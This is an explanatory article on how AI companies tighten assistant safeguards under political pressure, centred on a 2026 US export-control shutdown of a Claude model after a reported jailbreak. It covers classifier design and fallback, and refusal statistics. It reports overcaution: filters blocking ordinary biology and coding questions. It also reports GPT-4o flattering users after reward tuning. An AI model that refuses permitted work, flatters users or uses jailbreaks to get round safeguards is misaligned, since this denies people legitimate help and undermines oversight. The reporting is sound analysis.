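# How AI Companies Tighten Their Chatbots' Safety Rules After Political Pressure

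## What can a company change when it tightens an assistant's safety rules?

In late October 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced that it would restrict practical information about weapons and security systems for teenage users, even when a question "appears harmless", according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. The announcement followed a wrongful-death lawsuit and a public apology from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for not alerting police to alarming chat logs connected with that year's shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

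Widely used AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok each consist of a large language model, which is a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more of it, and a product built around that model, with user accounts, filters and rules. A guardrail, or safeguard, is any measure that limits what an assistant will do, or who may use it for which purposes. Governments, legislators and campaigners have repeatedly pressed the companies to change their guardrails, usually to make them stricter.

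A company that gives way can make changes in many places, and OpenAI's October measures covered several. UA.News' *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teenagers in ChatGPT*, which relays a Channel NewsAsia report, lists new limits on answers, a stronger system for guessing which users are under 18, automatic ending of chats in which a person dwells obsessively on violence, temporary suspensions, and notices to parents.

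### Where a company sets an assistant's conduct

A usage policy is a company's published list of what customers may do with its models. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for example, forbids using Claude to generate mass automated calls to voters that conceal their artificial origin. The policy applies to people and gives Anthropic grounds to act against an account, so editing it doesn't change the model.

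A behaviour document describes how the model itself should act. OpenAI calls its version the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its version a constitution. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company, which the model should write without first demanding an ethical justification. Some rules are fixed, so the model should not help with a bomb whatever the user says. Others are defaults, so the model should generally give a comic roasting to a user who asks for one, despite the default rule against abuse. OpenAI describes the document as "an interface, not an implementation". It records the behaviour the company wants, mainly for human readers, and the company has to produce that behaviour by other means.

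Training is the main way a company can change how its assistant behaves. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), engineers take a model that has already learned from general text and tune it on example answers written by people or earlier models. They then have it answer prompts and score the results with various reward signals, which makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In October 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 Instant to better notice signs of mental distress and point people to crisis services. But training is an imprecise way to control a model. In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes that had each looked beneficial alone, and the resulting version of GPT-4o flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger.

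The system prompt is a cruder and quicker tool. It is a set of hidden instructions, written in ordinary language, that the company places before every conversation. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison compared the prompts Anthropic published for two successive models and found a long new passage in the one for Claude Fable 5.1 that forbids reproducing lyrics, even a single chorus. But prompts seem to change a model's behavior less than training does. After xAI told Grok in July 2025 to give "politically incorrect" answers, New York Times tests found that its answers had moved to the right on more than half the questions but still leaned left on abortion and discrimination, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*.

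Safety classifiers are smaller AI systems that screen requests or answers and block those they judge dangerous. If a user asks Claude Fable 5 for code that exploits a software flaw, a classifier should stop the request and pass it to a less capable model from Anthropic's Opus line, which has its own filters. This handoff is called a fallback. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can set one off. The model can also decline a request without a classifier. In either case, developers who connect their own software to Claude receive a refusal, and a field in the response identifies any classifier that fired, according to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*.

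Companies can also apply different rules to users depending on their age, country or verified identity. OpenAI moves accounts that its system classifies as belonging to minors into a teen mode. Since 8 July 2026, Anthropic's privacy policy has allowed the company to ask consumers, but not business customers, for proof of age or identity, as Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reported. A company can also switch off a feature in a particular country (geoblocking). Verification can widen access too. Anthropic runs programmes in which security and life-science professionals apply for adjusted safeguards, an arrangement generally called trusted access. All of these measures depend on the company being able to tell which users a rule covers. When a US order barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models in June 2026, the company had no reliable way to check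 nationality in real time and suspended both models for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

A company can also change how it deals with users who may have broken its rules. Anthropic may warn, slow down, suspend or ban users it suspects of breaking its policy, and it reports child sexual abuse material to the authorities. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how OpenAI handles violent conversations, including referral to police.

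A company can also change its contracts with large customers, which are the least public layer of its rules. Anthropic's policy allows it to sign contracts that tailor its restrictions to the mission and legal powers of certain government customers, if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. A government agency and a member of the public may therefore use the same model under different rules.

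### What can change in hours, and who can see it

| Layer | How soon a change takes effect | What an ordinary user can see |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | On a date the company sets, often weeks ahead | The full text |
| Behaviour document | The text at once, the model's behaviour later | The full text, where the company publishes it |
| Training | When a new version of the model is ready | A release note, if the company writes one |
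| System prompt | Within hours | At most part of the text |
| Safety classifier | Within weeks or less, on the same model | Usually a notice when it blocks something |
| Age, country or identity limits | Often over weeks | A request for proof, or a missing feature |
| Bans and reports | As soon as staff or software apply the rule | The effect on the user's own account |
| Customer contracts | When both sides have signed | Nothing, unless someone discloses it |

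The best-documented timings come from the flattering version of GPT-4o. OpenAI finished releasing it on a Friday, changed the system prompt late on Sunday night to reduce the worst effects, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Restoring a stored model is quicker than training a new one. OpenAI had issued only five major updates to GPT-4o in the year since its launch, each of which needed new training.

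A company can also add or update a classifier without replacing the model. Fable 5 returned on 1 July 2026, less than three weeks after the US order, as the same model with a new classifier. Anthropic updated the biology classifier on 6 August, again under the same model name. An unchanged name is therefore poor evidence that a model's behaviour has stayed the same.

Usage policies change slowly because companies choose to give notice before new rules take effect. Anthropic published its *Usage policy update* (2025) on 15 August 2025, and the rules took effect on 15 September. The current text took effect on 12 November 2026, but ConductAtlas' automated archive, *Anthropic API usage policy*, had captured it by 21 October.

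The public can see less of a company's safety rules than its published documents suggest. Anthropic says in *System prompts* that it publishes only one version of its core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Classifiers have also been hidden from users. In June 2026 Anthropic apologised for hidden safeguards in Fable 5 and promised to make them visible, according to a statement reposted in Hacker News' *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*.

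### Tightening, loosening and two kinds of error

A company tightens its rules when its system blocks, restricts or reports more than before, and loosens them when the system does less of this. It can be hard to tell which has happened by looking at a single layer. The Fable 5.1 prompt that gained the ban on lyrics also lost a passage that had let the model end conversations with abusive users, which looks like a loosening. But when Willison asked the model about it, the model described detailed rules for ending conversations and attributed them to unpublished blocks of instructions. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but this one fits Anthropic's admission that unpublished versions exist. If it is right, Anthropic had only moved the rule out of the published prompt.

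Any filter sometimes blocks harmless requests (false positives) and sometimes lets harmful ones through (false negatives). Reducing one kind of mistake usually increases the other, because harmful and harmless requests can look the same. For example, an engineer checking her own company's software for security holes may type exactly what a hacker would.

Suppose a classifier gives each of a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful, a danger score and blocks those above a cut-off. A high cut-off might catch 900 of the harmful requests and block 1 per cent of the harmless ones, or 9,990. A lower cut-off might catch 990 of the harmful requests but block 5 per cent of the harmless ones, or 49,950. Lowering the cut-off would then block 90 more harmful requests and 39,960 more harmless ones, or about 444 harmless requests for each additional harmful one.

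Whether the extra false positives are justified depends on how much harm a missed case could do. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* defends the company's many false positives in biology by arguing that misuse could be catastrophic. OpenAI's October rule for teenagers rests on similar reasoning. It covers practical questions that show no sign of violent intent, so OpenAI accepts that some innocent ones will go unanswered.

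A more accurate classifier can reduce both false positives and missed cases. Building one takes development work, though, and a company under pressure may only be able to move the cut-off in the meantime. Secrecy also affects the balance between the two errors. When Anthropic made its hidden safeguards visible, it warned that visible ones are easier to work around and that keeping them robust would mean more false positives for a while.

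### What counts as political pressure

Political pressure means orders, investigations, threats of legislation, contract terms or public campaigns intended to change a company's conduct. They differ mostly in what happens to a company that ignores them.

A binding order leaves a company the least choice, as when US export controls took Fable 5 offline. A government can also block a product outright, as Malaysia and Indonesia did with Grok in January 2026 over sexualised fake images of real people. In the same dispute, LatestLY's *Elon Musk-Led xAI Blocks Grok From Editing Images of Real People* (2026) described a reported inquiry by India's technology ministry and an EU investigation that could end in fines of up to 6 per cent of global annual turnover. An investigation doesn't itself require a company to change anything, but a company that waits risks a fine.

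Legislation influences companies' safety rules both before and after it passes. *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT* (Curry, 2025) compares OpenAI's new principles for under-18 users with a package of California laws that the governor had recently signed. The principles covered the required guardrails on certain topics and the referral of teenagers to support services, but not the required reminder every three hours that the user is talking to an AI.

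Governments are also customers, and can make a change in the rules a condition of a contract. Officials may pressure a company informally in speeches, letters or private calls, which is usually called jawboning when it aims to restrict speech without a binding order. Public campaigns by parents, advocacy groups or angry users have no legal force, but they often prompt official pressure.

Private lawsuits fall outside the definition of political pressure, but they tend to arrive in the same months, so it is hard to tell which caused a change. Curry names both lawmakers and bereaved parents as sources of the pressure on OpenAI. The ban on lyrics had no evident political cause. Willison noticed that it appeared within days of the news that Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell were suing Anthropic, and doubted that this was a coincidence. If he is right, commercial lawsuits can lead a company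 to tighten its assistant's rules as quickly as pressure from a minister can.

### A change announced, a change made, a change that works

An announced change is one the company has stated publicly, an actual change alters what the system does, and an effective change reduces the harm at issue. Each needs its own evidence, and a company can make one without the others.

OpenAI announced its October measures first and planned to roll them out over the following weeks. The Model Spec also runs ahead of practice by design, since OpenAI usually writes it to describe behaviour up to three months in the future and concedes that training may lag behind the text. The company tests its models against the document with a set of sample scenarios that it published in March 2026. These tests are a better guide to actual behaviour than the document alone, though OpenAI wrote both the rules and the tests.

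Companies also make real changes without announcing them. OpenAI did not proactively announce its April 2025 update to GPT-4o because it expected the effect to be subtle. Outsiders can detect such a change only by comparing the system's answers before and after, so someone must have saved the earlier answers.

A safeguard's effectiveness is the hardest thing to establish, because a safeguard can run and still fail at its purpose. For example, OpenAI announced and built ChatGPT alerts that go out to parents when a teenager's conversation turns to suicide or self-harm. But when Common Sense Media, a non-profit that assesses technology for families, tested the alerts, they often arrived more than 24 hours later.

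## Why did the US government force Claude Fable 5 offline, and how did it return?

The June 2026 order against Anthropic is the clearest case of a government using legal force against an AI model because of doubts about its safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, called it the first time Washington had used export controls to cut off a commercial AI model already in public use. The controls lasted 18 days.

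Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Because it can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Everyone else got Fable 5, which had classifiers that blocked a wide range of cybersecurity requests.

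### The executive order of 2 June

A week before the release, President Donald Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. He had put off an earlier version, saying he didn't want to threaten America's lead over China, and the version he signed was slimmer, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer could ask whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", a label that the director of the National Security Agency would assign after classified tests of the model's hacking abilities. The developer could then let officials examine the model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, and could choose those partners together with the government. Under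 Section 3(c), none of this authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so on paper Anthropic did not need the government's permission to release Fable 5.

The framework also didn't exist yet, since the agencies had until 1 August to design it. Officials seem to have expected Anthropic to act as if it did. Several people told Fox Business that the government had made clear that this release would be the order's first test case (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* reports a complaint that the company had welcomed the order and then launched without waiting for a clearinghouse that could have signed off on the release. That complaint doesn't fit the order's text well, because the clearinghouse coordinates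 the finding and patching of software flaws and has no say over which models a company releases. A person close to Anthropic also told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before the launch and approved it.

### Three days from launch to shutdown

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told senior officials that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and obtained cybersecurity help that the model should have withheld. The complaint was surprising because Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Nolan found it unclear whether Amazon had tested the model on its own initiative or at the White House's request.

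Accounts of the next day conflict. A person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that officials gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw its newest model and had not previously mentioned a national-security threat. A senior official told Fox Business that the company had claimed its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. Someone close to Anthropic denied there was any retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. Both sides agree that Amodei spoke to officials that day. He argued that the bypass was narrow, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly told him he was making a bad decision.

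Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm. Until further notice, the company needed a licence before giving any "foreign person", anywhere, access to either model, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for not complying. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models kept running.

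Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, responded to the shutdown by comparing AI to electricity and saying that others can unplug any infrastructure they control.

### The government's case

Most of the public technical facts come from Anthropic, which published two long posts about the episode, the second with test results. Amazon declined to discuss its findings, and the government argued its side through letters, social media posts and unnamed officials. Press accounts of what the bypass could do therefore rely largely on Anthropic, which had filed for a stock market listing weeks earlier and had strong reasons to call the problem minor.

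Lutnick's letter formally based the restrictions on officials' fear that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to a Reuters report published in Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). US rules let the Commerce Department require a licence where it sees an unacceptable risk of this. But Bloomberg reporters who read the letter found no explanation of why the restrictions on these two models were necessary, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026).

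David Sacks, a co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the fullest public account on X the next day. He wrote that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both sides had broken through the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted abilities of Mythos 5. He said that the administration asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Sacks as saying that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". Sacks's account is second-hand. He opens his post by saying that he is setting out what he believes after talking to people inside and outside government (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). The person close to Anthropic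 who spoke to Fox Business said that the first call contained no details and that the company never refused to fix anything.

Unnamed sources gave other reasons. One official said the models had to stay locked until the government had hardened its own national-security systems, perhaps within a few weeks, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited a person familiar with the matter who said the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak.

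These reasons call for different remedies. Better classifiers would address a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, but they wouldn't stop a leak among the partners who had Mythos 5, and they would do little for a government that needs time to patch its own systems. The administration never said publicly which reason was decisive.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, was the most senior official to explain the decision on the record. He told a House committee that it "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026), but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He added that such assessments are the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Yet according to Anthropic, researchers from that centre tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the fix and agreed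 that they were extraordinarily strong. Both statements can be true, since strong safeguards still fail sometimes and Commerce may have judged even rare failures too dangerous, but Kessler gave no findings that would let anyone check.

Personal distrust also seems to have played a part. "They screwed us," one official told Axios, and another blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon's decision to blacklist it in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the new controls, though Sacks denied any connection between them and that dispute. A week after the order, Trump said Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026).

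### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order, mainly argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic had seen the bypass used to find a few minor flaws that were already known, and said that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. In the company's later tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

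Anthropic also said no tester had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Before the launch, its own teams and outside groups, including the US and British governments, had spent thousands of hours trying to find one. The company doubted that any developer could make a model immune to narrow jailbreaks. It argued that if finding one justified a recall, developers would have to stop releasing new models altogether. This is a serious point because the administration left comparable models on the market. According to Nolan, an administration official responded that no other model on sale exceeded the level of capability Mythos had reached.

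More than 100 security specialists and executives, including Alex Stamos and Katie Moussouris, supported Anthropic in an open letter to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. According to SC Media (2026), they called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. They also warned that the controls deprived defenders of the best tools while Chinese models with downloadable weights were only months behind. The letter's list of equivalent models closely resembles Anthropic's own, so the letter is better evidence of what practitioners thought than of what the bypass could do.

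Anthropic also objected to the procedure. The company supports a government power to block unsafe releases, but wants it to follow a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. Kessler told the committee that such letters, unlike licence applications, don't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

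Lawyers questioned whether Commerce had the power to issue the order. Fable 5 users send and receive text over the internet, while the model stays on Anthropic's servers. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the bureau had said that such remote use of software isn't an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The House had passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it. In addition, the regulation Lutnick cited deals with military-intelligence users in certain countries, but his order covered every foreigner.

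Commerce could reply that a rival can copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers, so access amounts to a gradual release of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak, because the rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States exempt the machine-readable form of a program, even though engineers can, with effort, work back from it to the source code. Rozenshtein, a law professor, was more sympathetic, and thought the legal framework at least plausible on its face. He noted that a model's answers might themselves count as controlled technology if they helped someone build tools for cyberattacks. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order on 23 June, a week before Commerce withdrew it.

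### Scoring the bypass

The two sides had no common measure of how bad a jailbreak is. On 30 June Anthropic proposed a measure based on four criteria, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Anthropic published no scores for the Amazon bypass, so both sets of scores below are inferences from what each side has said.

| Criterion | What earns a high score | Anthropic's likely score | The government's likely score |
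|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The user gets far beyond existing tools | Low: weaker models did the same | High: it opened the abilities of a cyberweapon |
| Breadth | One technique works for many offensive tasks | Low: it allowed one borderline behaviour | High: it opened Mythos 5's full cyber abilities |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack needs little skill or few attempts | Low: the output was routine defensive work | High: it removed a barrier to attacks |
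| Discoverability | The technique is widely known or easy to obtain | Low: one report, shared privately | Higher: several companies found a workaround, and a hostile group may have used it |

The disagreement over capability gain matters most. Anthropic scored what Amazon's researchers obtained, while Sacks and the officials who spoke to Fox Business seem to have been considering what a determined attacker might obtain with the same technique. Testing the technique on tasks that only Mythos 5 can do could settle this. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos 5, and the officials said it did but gave no example.

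Anthropic's position is weaker on the lower two rows. In arguing that the bypass was not serious, the company told officials that the jailbreak was relatively simple, according to Fortune (2026). But a simple technique scores worse on ease, other things being equal. If Fox Business's report that five companies besides Amazon had found a workaround is right, the safeguards were not very hard to get past. Semafor reported a suspicion that Chinese-linked hackers had already used the bypass, which would raise the discoverability score further if correct, but it couldn't establish what evidence the government had.

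Anthropic hasn't said how to combine the four scores, so a jailbreak that is easy to find but yields little has no agreed rank. The design also favours Anthropic, whose main defence in June was that weaker models could do the same thing, because the capability criterion gives a low score whenever that is true. No criterion covers who is likely to use a jailbreak, although the legal ground for the order was the danger of the models reaching foreign military intelligence.

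### How the controls came off

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily after the shutdown. On 26 June Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 US institutions, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. He wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for these trusted partners and cited "significant progress" in the talks, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The letter didn't mention Fable 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time".

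The government therefore first released the model that had fewer safeguards. This makes sense if officials cared mainly about who had access, because they could vet a list of institutions but not the general public.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. He wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", although an order four weeks earlier had ruled out mandatory preclearance. Fable 5 returned the next day on Anthropic's own services worldwide. It had a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

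In a letter that Reuters saw, Lutnick tied the decision to promises from Anthropic. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, the company had agreed to detect and address security risks, to cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity to the government. Commerce could reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments or if circumstances changed. Anthropic's own list, which it published the same day, is more specific:

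- Before the broad release of any model that materially advances abilities relevant to national security, it will give designated government partners early access to both the model and its safeguards, and assign technical staff to help them test.
- It will quickly notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share the new safeguards it builds in response, and supply its reports on threats before publishing them. It will also join the order's vulnerability clearinghouse.
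- It will set up teams for joint security research and provide computing power for government testing.
- It will work with the government and other companies towards a shared, voluntary standard.

It is hard to say how much of this is new, since Anthropic had already tested models with the government for nearly two years and describes the list as a mixture of existing work and new proposals. The company also promised to monitor the channels for reporting jailbreaks around the clock, and opened a programme for researchers to submit them.

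It isn't clear which change persuaded officials. The new classifier directly addressed the Amazon report, and the promises may have repaired some trust. But the government may have mainly wanted a delay. The June order had given agencies 30 days, until 2 July, to prioritise the defence of government systems, and the official who spoke to Axios on 12 June had wanted the models locked until those systems were hardened. If delay was the aim, the government might have lifted the controls at about the same time whatever Anthropic did to its filters.

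### The same pressure without an order

On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a "small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government". OpenAI had shown the government what the model could do before launch, and it limited the release at the government's request. It called this a short-term step towards wider release within weeks. Semafor described the partners as government-approved, which implies more official control than OpenAI's wording does. Sam Altman wrote that the process wasn't "quite" what the company considered optimal.

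OpenAI fared better than Anthropic because it gave in to officials before releasing GPT-5.6. Its customers didn't lose a model they depended on, and the company faced no licence requirement. But an informal request is harder to contest. Legion LegalTech had a letter to challenge in court, while a customer waiting for GPT-5.6 had only OpenAI's account of a conversation with officials.

The administration official quoted by Nolan said in June that any future model crossing the Mythos threshold would need to go through the government before release. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the restrictions but warned of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*. At the House hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the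 next company to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if its developer doesn't follow the voluntary route in the June order.

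## How was Fable 5's safety filter tightened, and what did that cost users?

Fable 5 came back on 1 July 2026 with a stricter cybersecurity filter, which mainly hindered programmers looking for flaws in their own software. But much of the strictness users met that summer predated the government's order. Anthropic had tuned the filter cautiously before the June launch, and the model's near-total block on biology questions was not part of the dispute with Washington.

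### From request to fallback

The filter works in two stages, according to SC Media's summary of the system card, the technical report Anthropic publishes alongside a model. First, a probe checks for signs of misuse in the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. If the probe flags something, a separate classifier makes the final decision. This probably saves money, since the classifier only examines traffic the probe flags. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the filtering system Anthropic introduced earlier in 2026 catches bad requests more reliably and costs far less to run.

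Anthropic staff write a set of rules for the classifier, develop training examples from them and train the classifier on the examples. Anthropic calls these rules the classifier's constitution, which is separate from the constitution that describes how Claude should behave. After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published an outline of how it sorts cybersecurity requests. Many of these requests are "dual use", meaning that attackers and defenders both have reasons to make them.

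| Class of request | Examples | What Anthropic wanted Fable 5's filter to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a system to test its defences (penetration testing), writing exploits, finding flaws that other available models can't find | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to identify legitimate users |
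| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many, but still block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow |

According to Anthropic's help page, when a blocked request falls back to an Opus model in one of the company's own apps, the user sees a notice and a label on the answer naming the model that wrote it. At launch, Opus 4.8 handled all blocked requests. By August, blocked biology questions went to the newer Opus 5, while cybersecurity requests still went to Opus 4.8.

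The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. The blocked request is still part of the conversation and can set the filter off again, so Anthropic suggests editing the message before switching. The filters on Opus can also block the request, which leaves the user with no answer.

Users can turn off the automatic switch to Opus, in which case a block pauses the conversation. For developers, the switch is off by default. Unless they have set up a fallback, a coding tool built on Fable 5 may stop at a refusal where Anthropic's own app would have continued with the weaker model.

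Anthropic's billing rules suggest that the filter blocks harmless requests by mistake more often in cybersecurity than in some other categories. If the filter stops a cybersecurity request before the model has written anything, the user pays nothing. Anthropic does charge for requests stopped at that point over biology, the building of advanced language models, or distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers. It says that charging disrupts coordinated attacks on the filters, and that these three categories had its lowest false-positive rates as of September.

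### Why Anthropic widened the safety margin

The safety margin is the set of probably harmless requests that Anthropic deliberately has a classifier block. Anthropic made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The model shares its abilities with Mythos 5, so a harmful request that gets past the classifier could do more damage than it would with an older model.

The margin also helps protect against jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks get a user only slightly past the point where the classifier would normally step in. With a wide margin, what the user gets there is probably harmless, whereas it would be dangerous if the classifier blocked only dangerous requests.

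Anthropic also chose a crude filter so that it could release the model sooner and refine the filter later. In the month before launch, it doubled the number of people working on the safeguards by moving staff from other teams, but separating harmful requests from harmless ones precisely takes repeated rounds of training and testing. The company has said that waiting for a much better biology filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

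The rarer harmful requests are, the more harmless ones a wide margin blocks for each harmful one it catches. In the earlier invented example of a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful, the stricter setting stops about 444 more harmless requests for each extra harmful one. About 8 in every 100 blocked requests are harmful under the looser setting, but fewer than 2 are under the stricter one, so almost everyone who then sees the notice has done nothing wrong. A fallback makes the stricter setting easier to defend, because innocent users get a weaker answer instead of a refusal.

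Anthropic judged that Amazon's bypass fell within this margin, then trained a classifier to block it more reliably. If that judgment was correct, the July change mostly blocked requests that Anthropic considered harmless, and its main safety benefit would have been a stronger margin. Officials thought the bypass was far more dangerous, and in their view the change fixed a serious vulnerability.

### The filter was strict from the first day

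On 9 June, three days before the order, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal" and would sometimes catch harmless requests. The company said that under 5 per cent of sessions had a fallback.

The filter was least selective in biology and chemistry, where it sent most requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to bioweapons, and cited a test of Mythos 5 as one reason for widening the restrictions. In the test, models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, for a kind of virus used to deliver gene therapies. Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models, although Anthropic hadn't trained Mythos 5 for the task. The same skill might help someone design a dangerous virus.

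The resulting filter flagged some very basic questions. The day after the launch, Understanding AI's writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and the filter downgraded the request to Opus. The question soon worked normally, so Anthropic was already correcting mistakes before the government stepped in. By then, an outcry had also led it to drop its hidden limits on requests about building language models.

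The filter blocked requests in under 5 per cent of sessions on average, but a biologist would have met it far more often than someone drafting contracts. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, collected outside testers' results for the June version. Fable 5 fell back in about 8 per cent of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's general index, mostly on science questions. The rate was about 35 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks with checkable results. Vals AI found that the model refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

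The measured loss in performance also depends on how refusals are scored. Vals AI published one set of results in which Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, and another in which every refusal counted as a failure. The score on its overall index was almost the same, at 75.14 per cent with Opus's answers and 74.92 per cent without them. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18 per cent and ranked second with Opus's answers, but scored 55.56 per cent and ranked 94th without them. That gap implies that the filter stopped at least 37.6 per cent of the questions. Counting refusals as failures overstates the loss for people using Claude's own apps, who received an Opus answer that was usually right, but it is a fair measure for developers who hadn't set up a fallback.

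Programmers seem to have had an easier time in June. Endor Labs, a software security company, gave the model 200 security-related coding tasks and saw no safety refusals. This is only one company's test, but the result fits Anthropic's stated aim of letting people write secure code and fix known flaws.

Anthropic also began keeping all requests to its Mythos-class models, including those from business customers, and the answers, for 30 days so that it could look for attacks spread over many requests. It promised not to train models on this data and to log every time an employee looked at it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation because it would have had to hand over its private questions.

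In return, the filter was hard to beat. One outside partner sent Fable 5 single requests for help with planning attacks, writing exploits and evading defences, some using one of 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and the model complied with none. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, although Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic itself reported these results, before Amazon's researchers found their narrower way past the filter.

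### What the July classifier added

Anthropic's success rate of over 99 per cent for the new classifier applies only to the technique that Amazon reported, so it doesn't show how well the filter would work against a new one. The company says that in the few cases that get through, the model may give some information, but too little to help an attacker.

Anthropic didn't say how many more routine coding and debugging requests the filter would wrongly block. Its outline lists debugging as benign, so blocking it is a mistake by the company's own standard.

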